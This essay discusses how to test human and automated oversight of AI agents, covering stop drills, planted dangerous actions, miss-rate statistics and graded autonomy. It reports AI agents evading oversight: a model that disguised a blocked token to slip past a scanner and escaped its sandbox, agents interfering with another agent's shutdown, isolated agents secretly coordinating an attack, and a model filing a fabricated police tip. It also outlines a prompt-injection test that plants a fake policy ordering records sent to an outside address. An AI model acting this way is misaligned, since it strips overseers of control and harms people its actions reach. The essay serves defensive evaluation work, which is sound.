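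Some of the tests should tempt the agent to break a rule. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recommends tasks that an agent can finish only by exceeding its permissions, so an agent that finishes one fails the test. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests hiding an instruction in a document that the agent has to summarise. The instruction might be written as a new company security policy that requires the agent to send records to a strange address.

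Testers can also use past incidents. OpenAI suspended internal use of one long-running model after it got around several safeguards. When a security scanner blocked an access token, the model split the token up, disguised the pieces and reassembled them as the code ran, according to ChannelNews' *OpenAI suspend un modèle après plusieurs contournements de ses garde-fous*. OpenAI later replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, and its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. Replays are a good way to check a repair, but the engineers presumably had those incidents in mind when they designed the safeguards, so a tester also needs cases the engineers have never seen.

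In the second test, the tester plants actions that look alarming but are harmless. For example, the agent might delete 10,000 files it created that morning, or pay a supplier twice in a day because two invoices were due. The share of these actions that the supervisor stops depends heavily on how odd the tester makes them, so it doesn't predict how often she will interrupt ordinary work. It can still show whether the supervisor is becoming more or less cautious, provided the tester keeps the mix of actions similar between rounds.

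Companies seem to publish less about this kind of error. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how often Control Room has ended a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without those figures, outsiders who know how fast Control Room is can't tell how much good work it interrupts.

### The stand-down drill

The third test measures how long a stop takes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have ceased all activity. The article recommends giving agents no system access until they pass.

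Tsipursky sets out a version for a broadband company:

1. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes. These include a notification waiting to go to a contractor and an account update waiting in a queue.
2. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission.
3. Someone checks independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, any tasks the agent delegated have ended, and the logs recorded it all.

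This exercises most of the shutdown sequence for the payment agent. The third step matters most. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main screen acknowledges the stop order while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. Control Room has a similar gap, since it cuts off the model's output but, as CIOL notes, the research process around the model may keep running. The 35 seconds therefore do not yet measure the time to a verified halt.

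The drill should include as many agents as will normally run together, since agents may behave differently in a group than alone. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a study of 17 models in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. The researchers worked in artificial settings, so the rates in an office could be different, but the results do show that a successful drill with one agent is weak evidence of how ten would behave together.

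Testers should report the slowest halt as well as the average. Suppose the deadline is five minutes, nine drills take 20 seconds each, and the tenth takes half an hour. The average is 3.3 minutes, which is within the deadline, although one stop in ten came far too late. The deadline depends on how quickly the agent could cause harm, so 35 seconds may be soon enough for an agent that drafts emails but not for one that deletes records.

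### Losing contact with the supervisor

In the fourth test, someone cuts the supervisor's connection while the agents are working. The agents should notice, stop treating her silence as consent, and do only what she has allowed for this case. When the connection returns, announcements she missed shouldn't take effect until she has had time to read them.

The tester should also cut off the monitor and the stop service separately, because the right response to each failure may differ. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that Control Room denies every request for model output if it becomes unavailable. This protects against an agent that can't be stopped, but one fault halts every research job. That is tolerable in research, but an agent that controls the cooling of a server room needs a different fallback, since halting it could destroy the servers.

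Official bodies have begun to ask for similar tests. In October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. One is to have a shutdown policy for monitor outages, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that a Pentagon unit wants to test AI models with a system that can simulate a failing network.

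Eurasia Review also recommends that staff rehearse running essential work without the AI, because a company that can't manage without its agents will hesitate to stop them.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the supervisor and her monitor catch all 60 of the dangerous actions that a tester plants. The true miss rate, p, could still be well above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

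- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- so p ≈ 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small

If an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions a year, as in the earlier example, the bounds work out as follows.

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as | Dangers missed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 14 |
| 60 | 5% | 5 |
| 300 | 1% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in ten years |

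A short series of tests can easily miss a real problem. Eurasia Review reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found agents taking unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a security test. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and some of the usual safeguards were off. If the true rate was about 8%, a test of only 20 independent runs would have had an 18% chance of showing no unauthorised actions.

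A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 475 trials instead of 300. The tester can't simply keep adding trials until the result looks good, and she should restart the count if someone repairs the fault that caused the miss.

Three hundred trials are quick to run on an automatic monitor, but with a human supervisor they would take more than a year at one planted action per working day. Planting actions more often would shorten the test, but people catch more signals when signals are common, so the result would overstate how well the supervisor catches rare ones. A company can therefore seldom show that a person misses fewer than 1% of rare dangers, and it should rely on automatic limits wherever it needs a miss rate that low.

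### Why copies of one model don't count separately

The calculation assumes independent trials, but trials on copies of the same model usually aren't independent. The copies have identical weights (the numbers that training produced), so a request that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. Ten junior officers trained at the same school, by contrast, still have different memories and habits.

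Suppose a tester runs 30 scenarios on ten copies each and sees no misses. The number of independent trials that this is worth depends on r, the correlation between the results of copies facing the same scenario:

- effective trials = 300 / (1 + 9 × r)

| Correlation between copies | Effective trials | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

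She can't estimate r from these results, because without any misses she can't tell whether copies fail together. The cautious choice is to count scenarios and ignore copies. The scenarios also have to differ in substance, since 30 versions of the same forged invoice are closer to one trial than to 30.

Repeating a scenario is still useful, because copies don't always behave identically. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* cites an experiment in which a model with deliberate randomness turned off answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because the way the computer grouped requests slightly changed the arithmetic. Repeats can therefore expose an intermittent failure, but they can't show how the model handles a situation the tester never thought of.

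Copies can also fail together because they communicate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Someone who assumed that each agent failed independently would have estimated the chance of this as close to zero.

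A separate monitor adds less protection if it misses the same dangers as the agent. If each misses 10% of dangers, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but 10% when both fail on the same cases. Building the monitor on a different model should help, though separately written software can also share faults. The tester should measure how many dangers the two miss together instead of multiplying their miss rates.

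### How naval officers keep their qualification

A company that has test results still has to decide how much discretion they justify. After the 2017 collisions, the US Navy changed what its officers must do to keep their discretion. The U.S. Navy's *CNSF Signs New Surface Warfare Watchstander Proficiency Requirements Instruction* (2018) announced rules that require an officer of the deck to stand at least one watch every 45 days, and an engineering officer of the watch at least one every 30. An officer who goes longer must complete a refresher to regain proficiency. Conning officers and junior officers of the deck must also have graduated from specified courses.

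These are minimum requirements. One quiet watch in 45 days is little evidence of how an officer would handle a crowded strait. Captains and executive officers are exempt, presumably because they don't stand regular watches, but they take over when a watch goes wrong. Someone who supervises agents shouldn't have the same exemption, because she needs recent practice in using the stop and in doing the work.

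Time matters less for the agent, because an unchanged model has the same weights after 45 days as on the first. But its surroundings change as websites alter their forms and fraudsters try new tricks. It therefore makes more sense to requalify the agent after each change and the supervisor at fixed intervals than to put both on the Navy's schedule.

### Graded autonomy for AI agents

An officer is either qualified for a watch or not, but software can adjust an agent's discretion by the minute. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes this for military agents. The system scores the commander's control from 0 to 1 on six measures:

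- how well the agent understands its instructions
- how much its behaviour changes when the commander corrects it
- how closely its beliefs match the commander's
- how much remains of its budget for irreversible actions
- how recently it checked in
- what share of the group still responds and behaves consistently

The lowest of the six sets the agent's discretion.

| Lowest score | What the agent may do |
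|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Carry on as normal |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Carry on, with more check-ins and closer review |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect itself, and get approval for anything else |
| Below 0.2 | Follow a preset safe routine |

An agent that misses a check-in is limited to reversible actions until it regains contact. The system also regularly sends the agent small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders, so that a failure to respond shows up before a correction matters.

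Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission in which an enemy feeds false sensor data to eight drones. The commander orders them to ignore the false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The lowest of the six scores is then 0.58, so the drones may take only reversible actions. The average is 0.78, which would have let them carry on. Using the lowest score prevents good results on five measures from hiding a bad one, which was also the problem with using a points system to sort actions.

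Nobody has tested the scheme's cut-offs. With six uncertain measurements, one will often be low by chance, so needless restrictions will be common. Some of the six are also hard to measure, such as how closely an agent's understanding matches what the commander meant. In the invented mission, the remaining budget is 0.71 after 33 minutes and can only fall as the agent uses it, yet 12 minutes later the lowest of all six scores is 0.86. The commander must have enlarged the budget, and a real scheme would need a rule about when he may do so.

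### A model update is a new operator

A supervisor shouldn't qualify a new version of a model on the previous version's record, just as a captain wouldn't qualify a new officer of the deck on the previous officer's. This applies even if the new version has the same name and scores better on every published test.

Better models can make old safeguards fail. The long-running model that OpenAI suspended could work for hours and look for another route whenever it was blocked. In one test it was told to post its results only in Slack, the company's messaging tool, but according to ChannelNews it found a weakness in its sandbox and reached a public code repository. A less persistent model might have stopped at the first barrier without looking for the weakness, so its clean record would not have been evidence that the sandbox was secure.

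Eurasia Review would also require reassessment after a new tool, a wider permission or a change in what agents may delegate. A change to the monitor should also trigger reassessment, since the miss rate was measured on the old monitor. The supervisor should record which versions she tested and, where the vendor allows it, prevent automatic updates. A new version can then start by proposing actions while the old version keeps doing the work, and take over each kind of action once it passes the tests for that kind.

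### Why fewer interventions don't prove greater safety

Companies are more likely to have usage figures than test results. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged how hard each task was and whether the work succeeded. Anthropic presents the figures as evidence that staff gave the agent more independence and got better results, which seems a fair reading.

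They don't show that the work became safer. Since many interventions have nothing to do with danger, they can fall without any change in how many dangers get through. Even a fall in the number of dangerous actions that people stop can mean opposite things. In this made-up example, a team stops 15 dangerous actions in one period and nine in the next:

| | Dangerous actions | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
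| First period | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Second period, if the agent improved | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Second period, if people paid less attention | 20 | 9 | 11 |

The team sees only the middle column. A mistake that nobody notices prompts no intervention. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that nobody detected it for 72 days. The team can distinguish the last two rows by using planted actions, because the tester knows how many there were. If people still catch 75% of the planted actions, the agent has probably improved.

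### When to widen, hold or withdraw discretion

The supervisor should set the conditions for widening the operator's discretion over each kind of action before she sees the test results. Widening it moves that kind of action one step, from asking first to announcing, or from announcing to reporting afterwards. The numbers below are a starting point for actions that could do serious harm but whose harm could be undone at a cost. For smaller harms, 60 trials may be enough.

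| | Widen if all of these hold | Hold if any of these holds | Withdraw if any of these holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers missed | None in 300 independent trials | Too few trials | A serious miss, planted or real |
| Needless stops | Within the agreed limit | Above the limit | |
| Time to verified halt | The slowest drill met the deadline, with all agents running | No recent drill | A drill missed the deadline, or nobody could confirm the halt |
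| Required calls | All made in 60 planted situations | A minor call missed | A serious call missed, or the agent got around a limit |
| Changes and records | Nothing has changed since the tests | A small change awaits a retest | A new model, or missing logs or monitoring |

Actions that could cause serious, irreversible harm should continue to require approval beforehand, however good the record. Even 300 trials without a miss can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 1%.

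An empty log is a reason to withdraw discretion because the supervisor can no longer tell whether her limits are working. Eurasia Review argues that the organisation should have to show that an agent's authority is still justified, and that missing evidence should narrow the agent's permissions until someone restores it. How far to narrow them depends on what failed. A missed forged invoice is a reason to withdraw discretion over payments. A failed stop drill affects everything that relies on the stop, so the agent should go back to only proposing actions until someone repairs the stop.

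These conditions are strict. A system with a true miss rate of 1% would get through 300 trials without a miss only about one time in 20. A system would need a true miss rate of about 0.23% to have an even chance of doing so. Some agents that deserve more discretion will therefore have to wait, which takes up more of their supervisors' time. The company can accept a weaker standard where saving that time justifies the extra risk, but it should decide this before testing starts and record its reasons.

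The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the October practices, which recommend outside auditors and advise companies to start or resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This is a vague test for leaders who also want the work finished. If the conditions for widening an agent's discretion are written in advance, an outside auditor can check whether the agent met them, and a leader who wants to widen it anyway has to sign the exception.
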